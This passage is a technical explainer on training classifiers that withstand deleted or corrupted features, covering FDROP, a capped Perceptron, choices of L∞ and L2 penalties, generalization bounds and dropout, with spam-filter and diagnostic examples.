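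The optimal average losses of the two programs differ by at most C, because the adversary never needs to split more than one feature, and a single feature contributes at most C to the margin if the inputs have length at most 1. Since every mistake has a loss of at least 1, this guarantee is useful only if C is well below 1, so that the classifier has to spread its weight over many features.

In their experiments, Dekel and colleagues mostly based each feature's importance value on how much the best single threshold on that feature reveals about the label, so the most informative features were the hardest to delete. In an earlier version of the work, they suggest that the value could also represent the price of a medical test. That seems backwards if test results are missing because insurers refused to pay, since an insurer is more likely to refuse an expensive test than a cheap one, whereas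 a high value makes a feature harder to delete.

### A Perceptron with capped weights

Even the smaller program takes a lot of time and memory to solve. Dekel and colleagues wrote a special solver for it, but the running time still grows in proportion to nd², and on MNIST the solver needed a server with 16 GB of memory. Their second algorithm avoids this by processing one example at a time. It adapts the *Perceptron*, a method from 1958 that adjusts the weights whenever it misclassifies an example.

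All the weights start at zero. For each example, the algorithm finds the permitted deletion with the largest shortfall. If there is no shortfall, it leaves the weights alone. Otherwise it updates the weight of every feature that survived the deletion, and the constant:

wⱼ ← clip(wⱼ + τ·y·xⱼ)

b ← clip(b + τ·y)

"Clip" moves any value above C down to C and any value below −C up to −C, which keeps the weights inside a cube. The weights of deleted features do not change. The step size is τ = C√(d + 1)/√(2n), which gives the best bound on the total loss during training. The final classifier uses the average of the weights over the whole run, which makes it possible to prove a bound on later errors.

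To see how this spreads the weight, suppose the algorithm has reached the uneven filter and then processes the four-word spam message three times in a row. Let the budget be two words, the cap 3 and, for easy arithmetic, the step size 0.5.

| Weights | Constant | Words deleted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | −2.5 | first and second | 1.5 |
| (3, 1, 1.5, 1.5) | −2 | first and third | 0.5 |
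| (3, 1.5, 1.5, 2) | −1.5 | first and fourth | 0 |

The first word has the largest weight, so the adversary deletes it every time and its weight never grows. The other words' weights grow until they reach it. The constant also rises, but legitimate messages in the training set would lower it again.

The algorithm needs to hold only one example in memory, however large the training set is. Dekel and colleagues consider it the more practical of their two methods because of this and because it is easier to program. Their other method, the linear program, seemed somewhat more accurate when features were deleted.

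### How the penalty spreads or concentrates weight

Both algorithms cap the largest weight, while FDROP penalises the sum of squared weights. A small example shows why this difference matters. Suppose one feature always equals the correct label, so each unit of weight on it adds 1 to the average margin. A second, noisier feature adds 0.5 per unit. We want an average margin of 1 at the lowest penalty.

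| Penalty | Cheapest weights | Average margin if the first feature disappears |
|---|---|---|
| L1, sum of absolute weights | (1, 0) | 0 |
| L2, sum of squares | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| L∞, largest absolute weight | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.33 |

Under L1, a unit of weight adds the same amount to the penalty whichever feature it is on, so all the weight goes to the most useful feature. Under L2, each further unit on the same feature adds more to the penalty than the last, so the weaker feature gets a share in proportion to its usefulness. Under L∞, once the first weight reaches a certain size, raising the second to the same size adds nothing to the penalty. With many features and a tight cap, most weights end up at the cap, as Demontis and colleagues point out.

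Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a more general link between penalties and adversaries. Suppose an adversary may alter the values in the training inputs, and the total size of its changes over the whole training set is at most c. Suppose also that no linear classifier gets every training example right. Then, for any weights, the worst total hinge loss the adversary can cause equals

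ordinary total hinge loss + c × (a norm of the weights)

A *norm* is a measure of overall size, such as the sum or maximum of the absolute values. An ordinary regularised classifier minimises the right-hand side, so regularising is the same as training against this adversary.

The proof rests on a simple observation. Whatever the weights are, at least one example is on the wrong side, and its hinge loss rises by exactly as much as its margin falls. The adversary can do no better than spend its entire budget on that example. How far the margin falls depends on how we measure the size of a change:

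| Measure of a change to an input | Greatest fall in the margin | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all features | c × largest absolute weight | L∞ |
| Square root of the sum of squared changes | c × square root of the sum of squared weights | L2 |
| Largest change to any one feature | c × sum of absolute weights | L1 |

In the first row, the adversary changes only the feature with the largest weight. In the last, it can change every feature by c, so every weight matters. Demontis and colleagues conclude that L∞ regularization suits defence against attackers who want to change as few features as possible, as spammers usually do. Before this result, the case for evenly spread weights had been mostly intuitive.

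Regularisation still doesn't replace FDROP. If features are 0 or 1, deleting K of them changes the input by a total of at most K, so it lowers the margin by at most K times the largest weight. With two deletions, this bound is 3 for the even filter, which is exactly what the worst deletion removes. For the uneven filter the bound is 6, but the worst deletion removes only 4 because only one word has a large weight. An L∞ penalty depends only on the size of the largest weight, whereas FDROP uses the words that occur in each message.

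The theorem also sets one budget for the whole training set, whereas a spammer can tamper with every message. Xu and colleagues argue that giving each example its own budget makes training too conservative, because it allows the worst to happen to every example at once. They cite evidence that a plain regularised classifier often does better than one trained with separate budgets when the disturbance is neutral noise. This supports separate budgets for spam but gives reason to doubt them in a clinic, where nobody is trying to cause the worst gaps in every record.

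FDROP keeps the L2 penalty and changes the loss. By the theorem, the penalty already protects against small changes to the inputs, and the altered loss adds protection against deletion. Xu and colleagues and *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) both note that earlier robust methods started from a classifier that was already regularised.

### Sparse classifiers and robust ones

A *sparse* classifier gives most features a weight of zero. Such classifiers are popular because they run quickly, use little memory, and let people see which features a decision depends on. Dekel and colleagues want "the exact opposite", because a classifier that depends on a few features is easy to disable.

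Globerson and Roweis note that FDROP closely mirrors feature selection. Feature selection looks for the K features whose presence lowers the loss most, while FDROP's adversary looks for the K whose absence raises it most. These will often be the same features, and Globerson and Roweis suggest selecting the features the adversary tends to delete. In early trials this did about as well as a standard feature selection method. Exact feature selection is hard, though, because the best case over selections is a minimum of convex functions, which generally isn't convex. The worst case over deletions is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex.

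Training against a fixed number of deletions also overlooks an advantage of sparse models, which is that fewer of the features they use go missing. If each test result is missing independently 5% of the time, a model that needs three results has all of them for 86% of patients, while one that needs twenty has all of them for only 36%. Each missing result affects the smaller model more, but it has fewer missing results on average. Training against an adversary that always deletes two features ignores this difference, because it assumes that both models lose two of the results they need.

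Demontis and colleagues tried to get some of both with a penalty that mixes the two norms:

(1 − ρ) × (sum of absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

Raising ρ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the weights more even, and lowering it makes more of them zero. This penalty is called *octagonal* because the region it allows is an octagon when there are two features. Evenness is measured as the average absolute weight divided by the largest, which is 0.5 for the uneven four-word filter and 1 for the even one.

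Several penalties were tested on a spam filter with 200 words and a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 keywords, under attacks that changed a few features at a time. The pure L∞ classifier was the most secure on both. The octagonal one was reasonably secure with far fewer nonzero weights. On the PDF files, it was also more secure than an ordinary support vector machine whose weights were more even. The attacker there could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. The evenness measure ignores this restriction, but security depends on the weights of features that the attacker can change in a harmful direction.

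Sparsity is an advantage against other attacks. When an adversary can change every feature slightly, the harm is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so the theorem of Xu and colleagues favours L1. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, likewise found that exploiting sparsity in images of digits helps protect a linear classifier against tiny changes to all the pixels. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) combines feature selection with worst-case training by using small perturbations to identify and prune unstable features. This pruning doesn't help with deletion, because a feature that is stable under small perturbations can still be deleted.

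A theorem in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) states that an algorithm that encourages sparsity can't be stable. Stability in learning theory usually means that removing one training example barely changes the resulting classifier, which is different from the classifier working well after a feature is lost in use.

One can also choose a small set of features with later deletions in mind. *Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties* (2025) does this for information sources, some of which may fail or be compromised by an adversary after selection. Its greedy algorithm adds the most useful source at each step, and the paper proves that the result is close to the best possible. A clinic could similarly choose ten tests assuming that two of the results will be missing, which would give it a reason to include tests that partly duplicate each other.

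## What can be guaranteed when deployment data are unlike the training data?

Worst-case training chooses weights by their results on the training examples, but we also want to know how those weights will do on later inputs. Dekel and colleagues prove bounds on the errors their classifiers make in deployment. They change the definition of the loss to get around an apparent obstacle to using ordinary learning theory, which is that the deployment distribution D(w) differs from the clean one and depends on the weights.

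### Putting the adversary inside the loss

Take a clean example (x, y) and some weights w, and define

worst-case loss = the largest loss that any permitted deletion from x can cause

The worst-case loss on an example depends only on the clean example and the weights. The average loss the adversary inflicts under D(w) therefore equals the average worst-case loss over the clean distribution. The training examples are independent draws from the clean distribution, so they can be used to estimate this average even though the deployment data are distributed differently. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, use the same approach for corruptions in general, writing the loss as the average, over clean inputs, of the maximum loss over corruptions.

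The simplest application is a test. Suppose an engineer has trained a spam filter and kept back 1,000 clean emails that played no part in the training. For each email, the engineer deletes the K features that contribute most to the margin and checks whether the filter still gets it right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent values strays from its expectation, then applies. With 95% confidence, the true worst-case error rate is at most

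√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.039

above the measured one, or about 4 percentage points.

Bounds based on the training examples are looser. Training picks the weights that perform best on those examples, so the bound has to hold for every set of weights that training might have picked.

### What has to hold in deployment

The guarantee covers every choice of deletions within the budget, whether they are random or reflect a doctor's judgement. If some inputs exceed the budget, their share of all inputs is added to the bound on the error rate. For example, suppose a diagnostic model uses 20 test results, each missing independently 5% of the time, and has a budget of two missing results per patient. About 7.5% of patients will have three or more missing. If the worst-case error rate within the budget is 10%, the overall error rate is at most about 17.5%.

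The tampering must also be of the kind that the loss models. A bound for deleted features doesn't cover a spammer who adds words typical of office correspondence. The distribution of uncorrupted data must also stay the same. If spammers start advertising something new, or a hospital begins to admit older patients, the training examples no longer represent the data the classifier will receive, even if no features are deleted or corrupted.

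The guarantee holds even if a spammer changes tactics every day, as long as each message stays within the budget. Dekel and colleagues worry more about a spammer who spoils features one by one over months. Eventually the damage exceeds any budget, and engineers have to design new features and retrain. The paper claims only that a robust filter lasts longer before this happens, which seems right, though the theorems don't establish how much longer.

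### A bound for all weights up to a cap

The first bound applies to linear classifiers whose weights all lie between −C and C, such as those the linear program produces. It assumes that every feature lies between −1 and 1 and that every importance value vⱼ is positive. To keep the proof simple, it also assumes that the classifier has no constant term.

As before, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features, and P is the total importance that always survives. Fix a number κ (kappa) in advance. Count a training example as a failure if some permitted deletion leaves a margin below κ × R/P, where R is the importance of the surviving features, and let f be the share of failures. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, all such classifiers satisfy

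worst-case error rate ≤ f + √(2fβ/(n − 1)) + 2β/(n − 1)

where

β = ln(n/δ) + the sum over all features of ln(4PC/(κvⱼ))

and any negative logarithm in the sum counts as zero.

This is a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which compares a distribution over classifiers fixed before training with a narrower one chosen afterwards. Here the first distribution covers the whole cube of permitted weights and the second covers a small box around the trained weights. Changing each weight by up to κvⱼ/(2P) lowers the surviving margin by at most half of what the failure rule requires, whichever features the adversary deletes. So if the trained weights pass on an example, every classifier in the box gets that example right with at least half the required margin. The sum in β is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of the cube's volume to the box's, and measures how precisely training had to specify the weights.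 Dekel and colleagues regard L∞ regularisation as the natural choice for this analysis because a box fits neatly inside a cube.

We can apply the formula to Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, most of them word counts. We set C and κ to 1, the budget to 10 features of equal importance, and δ to 0.05. Each weight then adds ln 188, or about 5.2, to β, and β comes to about 310. The bound would be 13.5% if no training example failed and 35% if 10% failed. A sharper form of the theorem, which must be solved numerically, gives 6.5% and 24%.

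The adversary has almost no effect on β. If its budget were zero, β would be slightly higher, at 321, because P is larger and the box correspondingly smaller. A stronger adversary worsens the bound by raising f, the share of training examples that fail.

### The averaged Perceptron

The second bound is for the capped Perceptron that processes one example at a time. When the algorithm reaches an example, it has computed its current weights from earlier examples only, so the loss on the new one is a fair test. Averaging the weights over the run turns these tests into a bound on the final classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average worst-case hinge loss exceeds the lowest that any weights and constant between −C and C can achieve by at most

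(3C + φ) × √(2(d + 1 + ln(2/δ))/n)

Here φ (phi) is the margin required of a complete input, which is the total importance of all features divided by P.

For Spambase with the same settings, φ is 57/47, or 1.21, and the excess is

4.21 × √(2 × 61.7/4,601) ≈ 0.69

The hinge loss is an upper bound on the error rate, so even if the best possible loss were zero, the guarantee would be only that the filter is wrong at most 69% of the time. This is weaker than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing. Reducing the guaranteed excess over the best possible loss to 0.05 would take about 876,000 emails.

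The figure of 0.69 is also optimistic. The proof requires the absolute values of the features in each input to add up to at most 1. With C = 1, the features can then contribute at most 1 to the margin, but a complete message needs a margin of 1.21. The constant can make up the difference for spam or for legitimate mail but not for both. A useful filter would need a higher cap, and with C = 10 the excess is 5.1.

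So this formula is unsuitable for deciding whether a filter is safe to release. The test on 1,000 held-out emails is far more informative. The bound is still useful because it shows what the excess depends on. The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Little of the looseness is due to the adversary, since with no deletions allowed, φ would be 1 and the excess would be 0.66 instead of 0.69.

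### Random false values

Both bounds apply to deletion. Dekel and colleagues extend the first to a form of corruption in which the adversary chooses up to N features to corrupt in each input, but the false values are random. The extension assumes that all feature values, true or false, lie between −1 and 1 and average zero. Every feature has an importance value of 1, and the classifier again has no constant term.

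A false value can add or subtract up to C, but random ones partly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that N of them together subtract more than

C × √(2N × ln(1/ε))

is at most ε. If the surviving features provide at least this much margin, the false values will rarely reverse the decision. The theorem states that the error rate under corruption is at most ε plus the share of inputs on which some permitted deletion leaves too little margin.

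For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, the required margin is about 7.7C. Ten false values could at worst subtract 10C, so relying on chance reduces the required margin only a little at this size. The reduction is much greater for larger N. For 1,000 false values, the required margin is 77C, compared with a worst case of 1,000C.

This is why redundancy helps. If new features are about as informative as the old ones, the margin from the surviving features grows in proportion to their number, while the noise grows only with the square root of N. For example, suppose every weight has size C, every feature is +1 or −1, and 70% of the features in each message point to the correct label. The adversary corrupts a fifth of all features, choosing only ones that point to the correct label. The uncorrupted features that still point to the correct label then make up 50% of the total, and those that point to the wrong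 one make up 30%.

| Features | False values | Margin from surviving features | Margin required for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2C | 3.5C |
| 100 | 20 | 20C | 10.9C |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200C | 34.6C |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000C | 109C |

With about 30 features or more, the classifier has enough margin. If the adversary could also choose the false values, it would exactly cancel what the surviving features contribute, however many there were.

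Dekel and colleagues conclude that with enough features, a classifier can withstand corruption as well as it withstands deletion, even if the corrupted share is arbitrarily close to 1. That is correct given their assumption of "reasonable feature redundancy", but the assumption becomes very demanding as the corrupted share grows. In the illustration, if the adversary corrupts 90% of the features, more than 95% must point to the correct label before corruption, which is true of few real problems.

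The noise must also be independent across features. A contaminated blood sample may well push several results in the same direction, and then the errors don't cancel. Ten such errors could subtract close to 10C.

### Learning with any known set of corruptions

Feige and colleagues study the case where each input has at most k corrupted versions, all known to the engineer. They treat learning as a zero-sum game and solve it with an algorithm that gives a weight to every corrupted version of every training example. In each round, an ordinary training procedure finds the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes, and the algorithm then raises the weights of the versions this classifier got wrong. The average of the classifiers from all rounds is close to the best possible mixture. However, the running time grows with k. If up to 10 of an email's 57 features can be deleted, k is about 54 billion,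 which makes the method infeasible for deletion. FDROP and the linear program avoid this problem because they don't need a list of the corrupted versions.

Feige and colleagues also bound the number of training examples needed to come within ε of the best achievable loss. For a finite class of |H| classifiers, the bound is (1/ε⁴) × log(|H|/δ), so halving ε multiplies it by 16. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, reduced this factor to 4 and extended the result to infinite classes, which they measure by *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a constant, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one, or 58 for Spambase. But their bound grows slightly faster than k times the VC dimension, which for deletion means trillions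 of emails.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed k altogether for problems in which some classifier in the class withstands every permitted corruption. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and also obtained the best possible rate when no classifier is perfect.

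| Result | Examples needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Feige and colleagues | (1/ε⁴) × log(size of class/δ) |
| Attias and colleagues | (1/ε²) × (k·VC × a power of log(k·VC) + log(1/δ)) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | (1/ε²) × (VC + log(1/δ)) |
| Ordinary learning, no adversary | (1/ε²) × (VC + log(1/δ)) |

The last two rows are the same, so preparing for an adversary needs no more data in this sense, whatever the set of corruptions.

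Both papers rely on *bagging*, which trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and has them vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each example has a one-in-two chance of being in each subset. When some classifier in the class is perfect, the proof is a counting argument. A robustly trained classifier gets every corrupted version of the examples in its own subset right. An example is called hard if the vote gets some version of it wrong when training leaves that example out. A classifier can be wrong about those versions of r hard examples only if its subset contains none of the r, which is true of one subset in 2ʳ. If there were many hard examples, a sizeable share of the classifiers would be wrong about many of them at once. That would take more distinct patterns of error than the VC dimension allows. The number of hard examples is therefore at most 60 times the VC dimension,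 however large the training set is.

For Spambase, that means up to 3,480 of the 4,601 emails could be hard, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 76%. As with the Perceptron, the bound shows how the error falls with more data, but its numerical value is useless.

Voting is used because every method that outputs a single classifier from the class can fail for some classes and corruptions, even with a VC dimension of only 1 and unlimited data, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019. This doesn't rule out using a single linear classifier trained against deletion, because k is finite in that case. Montasser notes that when k is finite, one robustly trained classifier is enough if a perfect one exists. The number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of k, and the natural logarithm is about 25 when k is 54 billion.

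Computation is a bigger obstacle. Montasser's method needs a number of robust training runs proportional to the *dual VC dimension*, which measures how many different ways inputs can divide up the classifiers. For linear classifiers, this is about the same as the VC dimension, which is 58 for Spambase. The method therefore needs some multiple of 58 runs, which can all be done in parallel, whereas an earlier method could have needed more than 10²⁰⁰. For other classes, the dual dimension can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension, and Montasser proves that in general no algorithm can use fewer runs, however much data it has.

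Each run must also find the classifier with the fewest worst-case mistakes. If some linear filter makes no training mistakes under any permitted deletion, a linear program can find such a filter. Otherwise, finding the best classifier is the hard combinatorial problem that the hinge loss was meant to avoid, and the guarantee does not strictly apply to hinge-loss training. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging would improve adversarial training in practice.

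The "no more data" result compares only the hardest clean distributions for each kind of learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that earlier work found particular distributions that require more data. The guarantee is also relative to the best classifier in the class. If losing ten features raises the error of the best filter in the class from 5% to 25%, more emails will bring the trained filter's error closer to 25% but no lower. Getting below 25% requires more redundant features or a better class of classifiers.

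### When the training records have gaps too

All these results need complete training examples, because computing the worst deletion from a record requires knowing its original values. *Learning with Missing Features* (Rostamizadeh, Agarwal and Bartlett, 2011) studies incomplete training records in which the missing values are marked. If the records and their gaps come from one fixed distribution, its method for filling in values and predicting at the same time has a generalisation error of order √(d/n). This bound depends on the numbers of features and examples in the same way as the Perceptron bound, but it applies only if the gaps in deployment follow the same distribution as those in training.

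They also consider gaps that follow no fixed distribution, and compare the learner with a rule that may use different weights for each pattern of gaps. Such a rule can be much better than any fixed weights. For example, if one feature always equals the label and another matches it 80% of the time, no fixed weights give a low squared error both when the first feature is present and when it is missing. But with d features and n examples, the learner's total loss can exceed that of the best such rule by as much as order 2^(d/4) × √n. With 57 features, 2^(d/4) is about 19,000, so the average extra loss per example may not become small until there are hundreds of millions of examples.

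Rostamizadeh and colleagues avoid this problem by making each weight depend linearly on which features are missing, so that a missing sensor reading can, for example, shift weight to neighbouring sensors. The average extra loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Dekel and colleagues restrict the rule further, using one set of weights for all patterns of missing features, which is partly why their bounds need only a moderate number of examples per feature.

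## Is deleting features at random during training enough?

Worst-case training needs special algorithms and guards against an adversary that many systems don't face. A simpler approach is to copy the training examples, set randomly chosen features in each copy to zero, and train an ordinary classifier on the copies. If features also go missing at random after deployment, and at the same rate, the copies follow the same distribution as the deployment data.

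### Averaging over every deletion at once

Training on more copies with randomly deleted features gives better results but takes longer. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) found in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* that the error on Amazon book reviews kept falling as they added copies. There are too many possible deletions to train on all of them, but for some loss functions their method, *marginalized corrupted features* (MCF), calculates the average loss over all deletions directly. This has the same effect as training on infinitely many copies.

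The calculation is simplest for the squared loss, (w·x − y)². Suppose each feature disappears independently with probability q, and the values that survive are divided by 1 − q so that each feature keeps its original average. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. A feature with value xⱼ becomes xⱼ/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

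(1 − q) × xⱼ²/(1 − q)² − xⱼ² = q/(1 − q) × xⱼ²

Because the deletions are independent, the variances add up, and the average loss over all deletions is

(w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) × (w₁²x₁² + … + w_d²x_d²)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the complete example. Random deletion only adds the second term, and the best weights still come from solving one system of linear equations. (The paper's formula for these weights has q(1 − q) where the variance it lists for this kind of deletion gives q/(1 − q).)

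Dividing the surviving values by 1 − q during training suits a classifier that will receive complete inputs. When features are deleted after deployment, the remaining values keep their original size. An engineer who expects missing features can therefore skip this step in training, and the learned weights will be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − q) to compensate.

The average can also be computed exactly for the exponential loss, but not for the logistic loss, which is more common in classification. Van der Maaten and colleagues instead minimise an upper bound on the average logistic loss, which takes about ten times the usual computation per training step.

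### A penalty scaled to each feature

The second term in the formula is L2 regularisation with a separate strength for each feature. Ordinary L2 regularisation penalises wⱼ², whereas random deletion penalises wⱼ² multiplied by the feature's average squared value. Changing a feature's units therefore doesn't affect the penalty, because the weight changes to compensate.

For example, take the earlier pair of features, one of which always equals the correct label while the other matches it 75% of the time. With both features and the label equal to +1 or −1, the best weights under the squared loss are:

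| Deletion rate in training | Weight on the first feature | Weight on the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.06 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.2 |

Without deletion, the second feature gets no weight. Even a 10% deletion rate gives it some, so it can determine the prediction when the first is missing. But the first feature's weight remains at least twice the second's at any deletion rate, whereas an L∞ cap can make the two weights equal.

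*Dropout* applies the same idea to neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it to reduce overfitting, and it randomly omits the network's internal units as well as its inputs. The aim is usually better accuracy on complete inputs. On five of six text classification tasks, MCF also lowered the error when no words were missing from the test documents. On the Amazon reviews, the best deletion rates were 80% to 90%, far higher than anyone would expect after deployment.

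Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty for *logistic regression*, a linear model that outputs a probability p for each class. For one example it is approximately

½ × q/(1 − q) × p(1 − p) × (w₁²x₁² + … + w_d²x_d²)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. A word's weight adds to the penalty only in messages that contain the word, and adds little if the predictions for those messages are confident. As a result, a rare word can keep a large weight if its presence is enough to make the prediction confident.

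Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. On examples with any useful features, dropout was right 73% of the time and ordinary L2 regularisation 66%. Over all examples, the figures were only 55% and 53%, because most examples had no useful features.

This is an advantage in ordinary text classification but a weakness against a spammer, who would first delete rare words with large weights, such as "hurricane" in the earlier example. The penalty also ignores the labels, because random deletion is equally likely to remove a feature whether it supports the right answer or the wrong one, while an adversary removes only features that support the right answer.

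### Handwritten digits with missing pixels

Van der Maaten and colleagues compared MCF with FDROP, the worst-case method of Globerson and Roweis, on the MNIST digits. They trained on 60,000 complete images of 784 pixels each and tested on 10,000 images with a set percentage of pixels deleted at random. With half the pixels deleted, MCF improved on ordinary training by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss. MCF with the logistic loss made fewer errors than FDROP at every deletion level. With the other two losses, it did so only when many pixels were missing.

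They conclude that preparing for the average case seems better than preparing for the worst. The experiment supports this for random deletion, but it favoured MCF. The test deletions were of exactly the kind that MCF trains for, and the settings for each deletion level, including MCF's deletion rate, were tuned on validation images with the same share of pixels missing. FDROP also uses the hinge loss while the best MCF classifier used the logistic loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preparing for the average case.

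FDROP is also hard to fit to this test. Half of 784 pixels is 392, but a typical digit has only about 150 pixels that aren't zero. An adversary allowed to delete 392 pixels could erase the whole digit, so FDROP has to train against one that deletes far fewer pixels than will be missing in the test.

### How much worse a chosen deletion is

Suppose one of a classifier's 100 features contributes half the margin and the other 99 contribute equal shares of the rest. Deleting one feature at random removes 1% of the margin on average, but an adversary who chooses which feature to delete can remove half.

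| Features deleted | Average share of margin lost at random | Share lost to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 54.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 74.7% |

The random column would be the same if all 100 features contributed equally, so the average margin doesn't show how much the classifier depends on one feature. The average loss does, because its penalty term adds up the squared contributions. With the squared loss, the penalty for this classifier is about 25 times as large as for one that spreads the same margin evenly. But the penalty is also proportional to q/(1 − q), so for a margin of 1 it adds only 0.0026 to the average loss at a deletion rate of 1%, compared with 0.25 at 50%. Training with more deletion than expected in use is therefore a crude way to get some protection against an adversary.

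Random deletion during training rarely removes the exact set of features an adversary would choose. At a deletion rate of 10%, the chance that ten particular features all disappear from the same copy of a training example is one in ten billion. At 50% it is about one in a thousand, but about half of the other features are usually missing too, so the classifier learns to cope with much heavier damage than the adversary can do.

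The difference between random and adversarial deletion is especially large for text, because most word counts are zero and deleting a zero changes nothing. Suppose a filter uses 10,000 words as features and an email contains 100 of them. Deleting 100 features at random removes one of the email's words on average, while an adversary who chooses which 100 to delete can remove all of them.

Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* how this can mislead researchers. They studied *graph neural networks*, which classify items in a network, such as linked documents or sensors, using each item's features and those of its neighbours. On three standard collections of documents, in which 90% to 99% of the feature values are zero, every method they tried seemed robust until 85% to 90% of the values were missing. On data with few zeros, such as sensor readings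 and clinical measurements, performance often fell when far fewer values were missing.

They also compared uniform random deletion with deletion aimed at the most informative features. They measured the F1 score, averaged over a range of missing rates. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. With targeted deletion instead of random deletion, their own method's score fell from 0.80 to 0.66 on data from electrical sensors and from 0.79 to 0.71 on patient data. In both cases the training data had the same kind of gaps as the test data, so part of the loss came from missing information that no method could recover. The targeted deletion was still much milder than an adversary's, because it did not depend on the values in each record.

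*TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, likewise tests random removal separately from removal of the most and least relevant features. It reports that models that do better on complete data also tend to do better after features are removed.

### An adversary that can't read the record

In one sense, dropout is a form of worst-case training. In *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) consider an adversary that multiplies each feature by a random number between 0 and 1/(1 − q), where q is the dropout probability. Each number must have mean 1 and be independent of the other numbers, the record and the label. For linear regression, logistic regression and related models, they prove that dropout noise is the adversary's most harmful choice, whatever the model's weights.

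The proof relies on the loss being convex. If a random number has a fixed average and range, the average of a convex function of it is highest when the number is always at one end of the range or the other. Here the ends are 0 and 1/(1 − q), and the average can be 1 only if 0 has probability q, which is dropout. The average loss in dropout training is therefore at least as high as under any other noise of this kind applied to the same examples.

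This adversary can't choose which word to remove from a particular message, because its noise doesn't depend on what the message contains. The theorem therefore covers sensors that fail independently, but not spammers editing their messages or doctors deciding which tests to order.

Blanchet and colleagues also suggest making q proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so that the training loss is unlikely to understate the true loss on complete data. With enough examples, this rule leaves almost no deletion in training. That makes sense for preventing overfitting, which is less of a problem with more data, but a larger training set doesn't reduce how often a laboratory loses samples. For deployment, it is better to base q on how often each feature goes missing, and van der Maaten and colleagues allow a different rate for each feature.

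### Does preparing for the worst cover milder damage?

Dekel and colleagues claim that a classifier built for an adversary can also handle milder damage. This is true of their guarantee, which also covers random deletions within the budget. But the guaranteed limit on error may be far above the error that actually occurs, and another classifier may have a lower actual error.

Suppose a diagnosis rests on four test results. The first is right for 95% of patients and the others for 80% each, and their errors are independent. One classifier gives them the weights (2, 1, 1, 1) and the other gives them equal weights. Each result counts as +1 or −1, there is no constant, and ties are settled by a coin toss. The shares of correct diagnoses are:

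| Missing result | Weights (2, 1, 1, 1) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| One at random | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| The most harmful one for each patient | 86.4% | 87.7% |

Equal weights are better against an adversary that can remove one result. They guarantee an error rate of at most 12.3% whichever result is missing. But suppose the hospital faces no adversary, and 10% of patients lack one result at random while the rest have all four. The error rate is then 6.8% with equal weights, nearly double the 3.5% with the uneven ones.

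Similarly, on MNIST, FDROP was only modestly better than an ordinary hinge-loss classifier when pixels went missing at random. However, training a classifier for the specific features that will be missing requires knowing in advance which ones they are.

### Training for gaps nobody has seen yet

Several recent methods add random gaps in training without assuming that they match those in use. Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, train a neural network that marks missing values explicitly. The training loss has three parts:

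1. the ordinary loss on each record as it stands;
2. the same loss after a random mask has hidden more of the record;
3. a penalty if the prediction for the masked record differs from the network's own prediction for the original, applied only when the network was at least 95% confident in the original prediction.

The method was tested on ten public datasets, with 0%, 15% or 30% of the values removed in training and in use. The results below are average AUROC scores multiplied by 100. In this test, some features disappeared at random, and the chance of losing the others depended on values that were still visible. XGBoost and CatBoost are widely used methods that combine many decision trees.

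| Method | Missing in training | None missing in use | 15% missing in use | 30% missing in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRRAMS | 0% | 91.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| CatBoost | 0% | 89.8 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
| XGBoost | 0% | 91.2 | 82.3 | 75.3 |
| MIRRAMS | 15% | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| XGBoost | 15% | 90.3 | 88.6 | 86.3 |

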